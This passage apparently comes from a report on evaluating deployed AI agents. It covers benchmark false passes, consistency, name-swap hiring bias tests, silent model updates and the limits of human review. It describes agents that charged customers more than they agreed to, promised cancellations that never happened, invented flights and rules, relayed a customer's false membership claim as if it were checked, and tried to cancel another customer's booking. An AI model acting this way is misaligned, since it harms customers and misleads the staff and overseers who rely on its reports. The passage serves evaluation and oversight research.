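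A false pass in this test is a good reason to examine a run, but it doesn't establish that a company broke the law or would be liable. The researchers wrote the rules from published regulations, and software engineers reviewed them, but no independent lawyer confirmed the interpretations. In the bank example, the agent has to give the notice before it asks the customer to confirm the draft, a checkpoint that Regulation E doesn't mention. One insurance rule requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim is entitled to do so. That rule comes from a company's workflow, not from the cited law, and agents broke it in 47 of the 466 false passes.

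### Four comparisons that expose a violation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations in an existing test called τ-bench, in which agents handle requests for an airline and a retailer. They work for Amadeus, a travel technology company. τ-bench gives credit mainly for the right final database, so they had GPT-5 read the full traces and make four comparisons. These are violations from airline runs that had counted as successes:

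| What the judge compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The agent's actions with the policy | The customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, and the agent charged $209 without asking again |
| Its statements with the policy | The agent promised a Gold member one free bag per passenger, when the policy allowed three or four |
| Its statements with the data it retrieved | The agent said a flight left at 5 p.m., when the flight data said 11 p.m. |
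| The actions it claimed with those it took | The agent promised to cancel a booking and never did |

The overcharged customer ended up with the right cabin, passenger name and bags, so the database matched the answer key. The final booking could not show that the customer had agreed to pay only a third of the price charged.

An inaccurate statement can also mislead the next employee who handles the case. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the account and found a regular membership, but when it transferred the customer to a human colleague, its summary began "Gold member". The run counted as a success because the agent had changed nothing in the database. This resembles sycophancy, except that the colleague received the customer's false claim in a summary that looked checked.

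In the case of the promised cancellation, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a basic-economy ticket, which the policy didn't allow. Mistral Large 3 offered to cancel it anyway and to add a $100 travel certificate as a goodwill gesture. It also offered a made-up flight on another date, without ever having run a search. The customer accepted the cancellation, but the booking was still active when the conversation ended. The run received full marks because leaving the booking alone was the correct result.

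However, the agent had no chance to keep its promise, because the model playing the customer sent the signal that ends the chat in the same message as its "yes". The same thing happened in the other Mistral run that Cao and colleagues describe in detail as a confirmed request with no action. They suggest that Mistral has a systematic problem with carrying out actions, but these two runs are poor evidence for it. The forbidden offer and the invented flight were still violations, whatever the agent would have done next.

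Cao and colleagues call a run like this a "corrupt success". The term is somewhat wider than false pass, because it also covers runs in which the agent ignored the customer's stated wishes or left a question unanswered. They tested three models, with four attempts at each task:

| Model and task set | Successes | Successes without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
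| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral had more successes than Kimi but fewer clean ones, so a company choosing between them by success rate would have picked the model that broke more rules. In the airline runs, GPT-5's most common violation was an action against policy, Kimi's was a false statement about policy, and Mistral's was a false statement about data. GPT-5 had few violations in total, but it was also the judge and may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

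### Respecting prohibitions without completing the work

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test by three Salesforce researchers, seems to contradict these results. It gave 16 systems 555 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and payments. Each task's requirements can include tool calls, their order, the final record and points the reply must cover. In 165 tasks, they also include prohibitions, such as tools the agent must not use or records it must not change. The systems followed every prohibition tested in 91.2% of the 2,640 runs of those tasks.

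The figure is so much higher partly because it covers only forbidden acts. An agent that forgot the bank's notice would not have broken a prohibition. When Banerjee and colleagues counted every requirement, the pass rate on the same runs fell to 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failed runs, the agent broke no prohibition but missed some other requirement.

Even 66.8% is far above the 13.8% that Yu and colleagues found, and better models can't explain most of the gap. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, the small GPT-5.4 Nano met every requirement in 65.5% of the tasks with prohibitions, while in Yu and colleagues' test the full GPT-5.4 passed on both outcome and process in only 20.8% of its runs. The tests differ more than the models do. Banerjee and colleagues check actions and records with code, and use a model judge only to assess whether the reply covers certain points. In Yu and colleagues' test,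 the judge also works through a checklist of what the agent should and shouldn't have told the customer, and the judge alone caught 329 of the 466 false passes. Either agents are much worse at notices and explanations than at tool calls, or the judge was too strict.

Checking the final record can also miss an attempted violation. In one of the Salesforce runs, GPT-5.5 tried twice to cancel an appointment that belonged to another customer. The booking system rejected both requests, so the record didn't change, and the agent's reply to the customer was acceptable. Banerjee and colleagues count the attempt as a violation, which is sensible because another system might allow the cancellation.

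The record still needs checking, because a run can pass the process checks and fail on the result. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly completed a $15.50 purchase and awarded 155 loyalty points. When the customer asked for details that the tools hadn't returned, the agent wrongly said it had made up the transaction, and later ran the purchase again. All the required steps happened in the right order, and the agent reported the right number of points for one purchase. The duplicate showed only in the loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155.

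### Whether omitted duties are harder than forbidden acts

Some of the Salesforce results suggest that agents skip required actions more often than they take forbidden ones. Of the 650 runs that failed despite an acceptable reply, in 508 the agent skipped a required action or did it too few times, and 95 included a forbidden action or detail. For example, GPT-5.5 took a $40 card payment and a $60 PayPal payment, sent both receipts and awarded the right loyalty points, but never wrote the two required entries in the company's audit log. The customer had no reason to complain, and the gap would appear only when somebody tried to audit the payments.

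These counts exaggerate the difference, because 529 tasks required an action and only 136 prohibited an action or detail. The rates are closer, though they vary by system: agents took every required action in 70% to 90% of the tasks that required any, and obeyed every prohibition in 85% to 95% of the tasks that had any.

Even the rates aren't a fair comparison, since an agent that does nothing respects every prohibition. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest rate of respecting prohibitions, at 95.2%, but it also made the fewest tool calls and ranked 14th of the 16 systems overall. The software running the models also offered only some of the tools at each turn, so an agent may have avoided a forbidden tool because it wasn't available.

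*PolicyGuide* (2026) provides separate evidence, based on fixed rules instead of a model judge, that agents often skip steps. It examined successful runs in which an agent changed a record, and checked whether the agent had first looked up the information the policy required. A standard agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. The changes may all have been right, as when an agent refunds an eligible order without checking that it is eligible.

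*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports contrary evidence. In long conversations, several models kept including required phrases but increasingly broke prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. Gamage included easy and hard rules of both kinds, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But all of them were formatting rules, and the required phrases belonged in every message. A legal notice is due once, in certain cases, so the agent has to recognize when to give it. Having to recognize the right time may affect compliance more than whether the rule requires or forbids something. In the Salesforce test's business tasks, missing steps were the more common reason for failure, but that test didn't balance its duties and prohibitions for difficulty as Gamage did.

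### How grading errors and flawed tasks affect the count

Yu and colleagues fail a run if the judge finds a single fault, so small errors by the judge can add up. If the judge assesses ten items, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of perfect runs would fail.

To see how often the judge was wrong, an expert graded 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini, and Yu and colleagues compared the verdicts:

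| | Judge passed the process | Judge failed the process |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed it | 23 | 4 |
| Expert failed it | 10 | 83 |

The judge failed 87 runs and the expert failed 93, so the judge slightly understated the violation rate on these runs. This gives some reassurance about the 55.5% figure, but the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge. The expert could also assess only whether a run broke the test's rules, not whether the rules were right.

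The same judge would be much less reliable with a better agent. It wrongly failed 4 of the 27 runs that the expert had passed, or about 15%. If an agent followed the process in 95 of 100 runs, the judge would wrongly fail about 14 of those and catch four or five of the real violations. The company would see a violation rate of about 18% when the true rate was 5%.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes, and confirmed 124 of them. Without the false alarms, the airline's shares would fall only slightly, from 27–78% to 25–74%. But the reviewers knew the judge's verdicts, and their own grading wasn't always consistent, so a single verdict can be uncertain. For example, when the customer with the family emergency asked to add insurance to the existing booking, both GPT-5 and Mistral replied that this was impossible. Cao and colleagues describe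 GPT-5's refusal as correct, but list Mistral's as an invented rule. This doesn't change the total, because Mistral's run contained other violations.

Flawed tasks can distort the results in both directions. In the same emergency, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change the ticket and offered to book a new flight. The customer agreed, but again the chat ended before the agent could act. If the agent had made the booking, τ-bench would have scored the task as a failure, because the answer key allowed no change to the database. When Cao and colleagues reviewed the trace, they counted the missing booking as a claimed action that never happened, though they acknowledge that the simulation caused it.

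The choice of rules can affect the pass rate even more than the choice of judge. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit forms itself, and the share of tasks it passed on both outcome and process fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Almost all of the drop came from rules about submission, including one that still banned the agent from submitting anything. Without those rules, the rate was 18.3%.

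Errors in the automatic checks can also make agents look better than they are. In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, an auditor judged 16 selected runs without seeing the automatic results and rejected two that the code had accepted. In one, the customer had asked only for a receipt, but the agent made another $55 payment. The task had no rule about the number of payments, so the code accepted the run. The 91.2% therefore covers only the prohibitions written into the tasks.

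### Building the procedure into the software

A company can have its software enforce some steps instead of relying on the agent to remember them. The shop's payment tool could reject a refund until the system has recorded a successful identity check. In Yu and colleagues' standard set-up, the software submits a form only after the customer has confirmed it. But such a control protects only its own step. GPT-5.4 did about equally well on the remaining rules with and without the confirmation control, and a bank's agent could still forget the notice about the letter.

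Guiding the agent through the whole procedure seems to help it complete the intermediate steps, though it still skips some. The system that *PolicyGuide* describes reduced the share of changes made without a required lookup from 25.4% to 15.6% in airline tasks and from 47.6% to 34.7% in retail tasks.

The company also has to put each check in the right place. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass a check at every step and still break the policy as a whole. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above €200. The agent checks a €180 refund, which needs no approval, and a later step adds €30 for return postage. The payment tool then pays €210 without approval, even though no step has broken its own rule. The shop can prevent this by checking the total immediately before payment.

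Software can't easily enforce what an agent says, so somebody still has to read a sample of conversations. For a refund, a reviewer with the trace open can check that the agent verified the customer's identity before making the payment, described the returns policy correctly, quoted an amount that matches the order, and made a tool call for every action it claimed. The last check is a good place to start because it has a yes-or-no answer. If the agent said "I've cancelled the replacement", the trace should contain a successful cancellation.

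## Failures visible only across many answers

A trace can't show every failure, because some appear only when someone compares conversations. Suppose two of the shop's customers complain that their parcels arrived four days late. The policy lets the agent offer either an apology or a €10 voucher. One customer gets the voucher and the other the apology. A reviewer who reads either conversation alone finds nothing wrong, and can't tell whether customers with certain names usually get the voucher, or whether the agent stopped offering it on the day the model's supplier released an update.

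### Succeeding every time

Most tests report how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. A business that handles the same request repeatedly also needs to know how consistently the agent succeeds. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of *k* repeated runs.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run, and the result of one run doesn't change the chances of another, its chance of succeeding on eight runs in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

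| Chance of success on each run | Succeeds on all 3 runs | Succeeds on all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 17% |
| 90% | 73% | 43% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% |

A demonstration of three runs can therefore easily make an unreliable agent look perfect.

The formula doesn't work if a company knows only its agent's average success rate, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the shop's agent handles ten kinds of request, always succeeding on nine and always failing on the tenth. Its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. If it instead always succeeds on five kinds and succeeds 80% of the time on the other five, its average is still 90%, but its pass^8 is about 58%.

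Repeated runs of the same task can also fail together. If retrieval returns the old 30-day policy, all eight customers who ask about returns may get the wrong deadline. A fault on the supplier's servers can spoil every run made in the same hour. The company therefore has to repeat each task, preferably on different days, and count the failures.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

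Each task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that fails every time is rated perfectly consistent.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. The scale is strict, since one failure in five runs removes almost two-thirds of a task's score. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but a broader reliability score that includes consistency rose only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, which may do better.

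Companies often try to remove the variation by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever a model offered it, and the results still varied. A server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes how the computer rounds its calculations. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, which then affects the rest of the run.

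The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Order matters in procedures such as the shop's refund, where the identity check has to come before the payment. Some models were also sensitive to wording, so a customer who writes "end my plan" may get a different result from one who writes "cancel my subscription". A useful test of the shop's agent would repeat each request several times in the same words and then several times in different words.

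### Changing only the name

Inconsistency is more serious when it follows a pattern. A company that uses a model to screen job applications could reject more applicants from one group, with a plausible reason each time. Comparing the groups' rejection rates isn't enough to show that the model caused the gap, because the groups may also differ in experience or education.

A paired test removes those differences. The tester submits two versions of an application separately, identical except for the name or another sign of group membership. Economists have long used this method to test human employers.

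Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method to test 14 models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model judged one candidate at a time, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model. They also ran a similar test for gender on 13 of the models.

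GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, so the model's interview rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White names. None of the newer models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. These are four of the results:

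| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points in favour of White names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Random variation between runs can't easily explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap, since it would favour each group about equally often. But Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal between generations of models, and they tested only one model from the older generation. They suggest that developers' later training caused the change, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

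Other experiments found that models favour women when choosing whom to interview or hire. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias didn't fix the problem. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar preference for women in a Japanese setting, where explicit fairness instructions didn't fix it either.

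Research on pay has found the opposite pattern. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior one. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

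However, the versions also differed in their descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior one. Part of the pay gap therefore came from the descriptions.

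The results on hiring and pay may both be right, because a model can favour women in one decision and men in the other. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men but recommended lower pay for the women. A company that uses a model for both decisions has to test both, with the instructions and job descriptions it uses in practice.

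It also needs many pairs. If a company tested 200 pairs on a model with GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias, it would expect about 12 pairs with different answers, eight favouring the White name and four the Black one. Even without bias, 12 such pairs would split at least that unevenly about 39% of the time by chance. The company should also use many names for each group, because a single name can suggest age or income as well as race. Submitting some applications twice without changes shows how often the model's answer varies anyway.

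### Comparing selection rates

A company can also monitor the decisions it has already made. Suppose its model shortlists 30% of women and 45% of men. The selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

30% ÷ 45% = 0.67

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline for this ratio in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The company's ratio is 0.67, so it has good reason to investigate, though the ratio alone doesn't show whether it broke discrimination law.

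The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men are selected, the ratio is also 0.67, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. With the same selection rates and 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The ratio between two groups' interview rates also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. A gap of 2.12 points between rates of 45% and 42.88% gives a ratio of 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold. The same gap between 10% and 7.88% gives 0.79, just below it. In both cases, about 212 fewer people out of 10,000 get an interview, so a company that checks only whether the ratio is above 0.8 can overlook a consistent bias that affects hundreds of applicants.

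The guideline covers selection, so it wouldn't apply to the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues studied. Even if a company used the same ratio for pay, the largest gap in the study would give 0.97 and raise no concern.

A company needs paired tests to isolate the effect of a name, which selection rates can't do. It also needs selection rates, which cover real applicants, because paired tests can miss other sources of unequal treatment. For example, a model might mark down gaps in employment. If women in the applicant pool have more gaps, fewer of them will reach the shortlist, even though changing the name on an application makes no difference.

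### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier may replace a model after a company has thoroughly tested its system. In spring 2025, Google offered its March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro under a name ending in "preview-03-25". On 6 May it released a newer version, and Kilpatrick (2025), a product manager at Google, wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the old name "now points to the most recent version". Software that requested the March model therefore received answers from the May one. Kilpatrick presented this as a convenience, because customers would get the improved model without doing anything.

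Many customers discovered the change from its effects. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that requests that had taken 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another found the May model's name in the technical details returned with an answer, although the request had specified the March model. One team's internal tests began to fail consistently. A paying customer spent hours looking for the fault in their own code.

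Google announced the replacement, but whether the new model was worse is less certain. People with complaints are more likely to post in such a thread. One participant who preferred the March version still thought the May one followed instructions better, though another disagreed. Others pointed out that Google's documentation allowed preview models to change without notice. Even a better model can break a system that a company has carefully adjusted to the old one.

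Some effects of the update were easy to see. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that apps for trauma survivors stopped working properly because the model's safety settings no longer seemed to take effect. Effects were harder to see in cases like that of the developer who used the March model to compare legal texts, because a missed difference between two contracts produces no error message.

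### What fixing the version prevents

The usual precaution is to "pin" the version by requesting a dated model name instead of a general one. Providers intend to change the model behind a general name over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Pinning normally prevents such replacements and lets the company test a new version before switching to it.

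Pinning a dated model works only if the supplier keeps that model unchanged, which Google didn't do in May 2025. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine model developers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could pin to a fixed version. None gave customers a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in the developer's published safety tests. Recording the model name returned with each answer would have exposed Google's switch, but customers still have to trust the supplier to report that name correctly.

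The model can also stay the same while its answers get worse. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers and software degraded some of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company began investigating after user complaints increased.

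Changes to the software around a model can have a similar effect. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. Companies that called the models directly from their own software were unaffected. Pinning the model would not have protected Claude Code users, because the model hadn't changed.

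Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in a hosted model without reading any of its answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models, none of which were among the 19 they monitored at OpenAI.

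The method costs about 14 cents a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services available through one large gateway supplied the probabilities. No supplier confirmed a change, although one said it made changes regularly. New hardware can also cause a shift, so a shift doesn't show whether the answers got worse and is best treated as a reason to look more closely.

A company that reruns its test questions because it suspects a model has changed first needs to know how often the answers differ when the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which answers from the same version of a model differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7%, about seven of 100 answers would differ on a second run without any change. Nine different answers would therefore be weak evidence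 of a change, while 25 would be strong evidence, even if the model's name was still the same.

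## What human reviewers catch and miss

Almost every check described so far ends with a person deciding whether to trust an output. In Wu's study, readers found about 70% of the silent incidents, but that figure doesn't measure how many wrong outputs they had already read and accepted. Researchers measure that by giving people answers that contain known errors and counting how many they miss.

### Automation bias and fluent text

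Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias. Checking an answer takes much longer than accepting it, because the reviewer has to find the right document, read the relevant passage and perhaps correct the result.

People use shortcuts to decide which answers to check. A colleague who hasn't understood a problem often writes a memo that rambles or turns vague at the difficult point, and the reader slows down there. A language model's text often stays fluent at such points, so the reader has no cue to slow down.

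*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment showing that good writing can mislead. The researchers asked 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group which of a fictional company's brands had the most growth potential. The consultants had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the instructions and files.

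| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus a guide to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The two groups with GPT-4 worked faster than the consultants without AI, but their combined rate of right answers was 19 percentage points lower. The graders who scored coherence didn't know the right answer. Among consultants without AI, wrong recommendations scored 5.3 on average and right ones 6.0, so coherence was a slight clue to correctness. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. A manager who trusted the most coherent memo would often have preferred a wrong one written with AI to a right one written without it.

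Warnings seem to have done little. Analysts at the consulting firm noted that even participants who knew the tool might be wrong "did not challenge its output" (Axios, *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive*, 2023). The prompting guide didn't help either and may have made things worse, although chance could explain the gap between the two AI groups.

The researchers chose this task to defeat the model, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads consultants in general. On 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, other consultants worked faster with it and produced better answers. The model dates from spring 2023, and current ones might well solve the brand problem. But the consultants didn't recognize that the model would fail this task, even though the work was familiar to them, and a better model doesn't remove the difficulty of recognizing which tasks it will fail.

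### Which errors people notice

The consultants could use GPT-4 however they liked, so their results reflect other effects as well as poor checking. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested checking more directly, in the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias.

Each participant, recruited online, saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

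| Error in the suggested figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Changed or swapped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. For the third, they also had to apply written rules, such as that a figure must cover the whole company. They caught fewer than half of the errors of this third kind, which is worse than chance. They also rejected correct figures they didn't understand. One suggestion was correct, but participants had to know two methods of counting emissions from electricity to see why, and only 21% accepted it.

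This is a problem for anyone reviewing business figures, because the most common database error, a missing or wrong filter, is of the third kind.

Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this extra effort made them correct fewer errors. But they rejected fewer good figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the other half. Neither score is impressive, since rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%. A small bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

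People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, though fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without an AI suggestion, so their experiment can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task. Some people might have misread the rules even without a suggestion.

### Experts who knew the tool could be wrong

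*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, with the instruction "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy". They didn't know that the researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points off on a five-point scale.

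The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors, counting each expert's verdict separately, and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of the largest errors, which were four points off.

False alarms add up when most outputs are right, as with the model judge that graded customer-service runs. Suppose reviewers with these rates check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. They flag 44 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the right ones, so two-thirds of their flags are mistaken, and they miss 56 errors.

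Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself, so errors that depend on outside knowledge would probably be harder to catch. For example, one biology video contained an unplanned error that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the video as essentially correct when they scored it alone, but the AI caught the mistake. A model's review can therefore sometimes fill gaps in reviewers' knowledge, even though reviewers miss many of the model's errors.

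### How long a reviewer should check

Nobody can check every output until it is certainly right, so a company has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a model from the theory of search, which mathematicians developed to plan how long to look for a hidden target. An independent researcher, Lijo measures everything in minutes of working time:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
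|---|---|---|
| *V* | Time the reviewer spends checking a draft | To be decided |
| κ (kappa) | Average time needed to find an error, if there is one | 5 minutes |
| *q* | Share of drafts that contain an error | 10% |
| *R* | Time to repair an error the reviewer finds | 10 minutes |
| *c* | Time an error costs later if it escapes | 600 minutes |
| *q*† | Error rate above which checking pays | To be calculated |

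If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V* ÷ κ)

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. With κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes and 86% in 10. Each further minute finds fewer, because most of the errors have already turned up.

A minute of checking costs one minute, and finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes. At the start, the chance of finding an error is about *q* ÷ κ per minute, so checking pays only if (*q* ÷ κ) × (*c* − *R*) is more than 1. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

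*q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*) = 5 ÷ 590 = 0.85%

Above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves only one minute. With ln for the natural logarithm, which reverses exp, that point comes after

κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†) = 5 × ln(10% ÷ 0.85%) = 12.3 minutes

After this much checking, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. This escape rate equals the threshold *q*† and doesn't depend on how many errors the drafts had to begin with.

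A reviewer who misjudges the error rate will check for the wrong length of time. The next table keeps the true rate at 10% and changes only what the reviewer believes. The last column adds checking, repairs and the later cost of escaped errors:

| Believed error rate | Checking time | Drafts with an escaped error | Average total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% | 52 minutes |
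| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18 minutes |
| 100% | 23.9 minutes | 0.08% | 25 minutes |

An overconfident reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes on each draft but loses the company about 33 minutes overall. Excessive suspicion wastes only 7 minutes, so it is the safer mistake. A reviewer's colleagues may think the opposite, because time spent checking shows on a timesheet and the time lost later is often somebody else's.

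In this model, a more accurate AI speeds up the work but does not make the result more accurate. If the error rate fell from 10% to 2%, the best checking time would fall to 4.3 minutes, but 0.85% of drafts would still contain an error. Making errors easier to find improves both speed and accuracy. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time would be 7.9 minutes, and 0.42% of drafts would still contain an error.

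The formula also shows when not to check. Suppose a wrong reply to one of the shop's customers takes 30 minutes to sort out later or 2 minutes to fix before it is sent, and checking each reply for errors takes 2 minutes on average. The threshold is then 2 ÷ 28, or about 7%. If 1% of replies were wrong, checking all of them would take more time than it saved, unless some mistakes took far longer to sort out than others.

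### Which assumptions carry the result

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one important error, that repairs work, and that the reviewer weighs all later costs, including costs to other people. The constant escape rate depends mainly on two further assumptions: the reviewer has the same chance of finding a remaining error in every minute, and decides on the checking time in advance. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error found, the escape rate in the example falls slightly, to 0.77%. If the chance of finding a remaining error changes from minute to minute, the logarithmic formula no longer holds. The conclusion about overconfidence is more general, because Lijo proves that, for any pattern of search, overconfidence never leads to more checking or fewer escaped errors.

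Steady search is the most doubtful assumption, since it implies that a reviewer who looks long enough will find any error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, total time on the task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although an analysis that controlled for other differences found that slower participants did somewhat better. If a reviewer doesn't know that warranty repairs are excluded from revenue, another ten minutes with the figure may not help. The model also leaves out false alarms, which were common among Dong and colleagues' experts.

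Lijo tested some of the predictions on AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs and could look up nine lines in the companies' accounts, each of which took a stated number of minutes. When 30% of the briefs had a planted error and the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the prompt gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups on average, and 22.5% of all the briefs kept a wrong figure. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error.

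This supports the prediction that overconfidence reduces checking, at least when the reviewer is a model that receives the costs in its instructions. It doesn't support the formula for checking time, because the reviewer nearly always looked up either nothing or all nine lines. How closely people would follow either prediction is still unknown. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias, so it makes sense to tell reviewers the system's measured error rate on the task they are reviewing.

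### The break-even cost of an error

A company may not know how long its reviewers take to find errors, but it can still compare the time an AI saves with the extra errors it causes. Lijo's break-even cost is

minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

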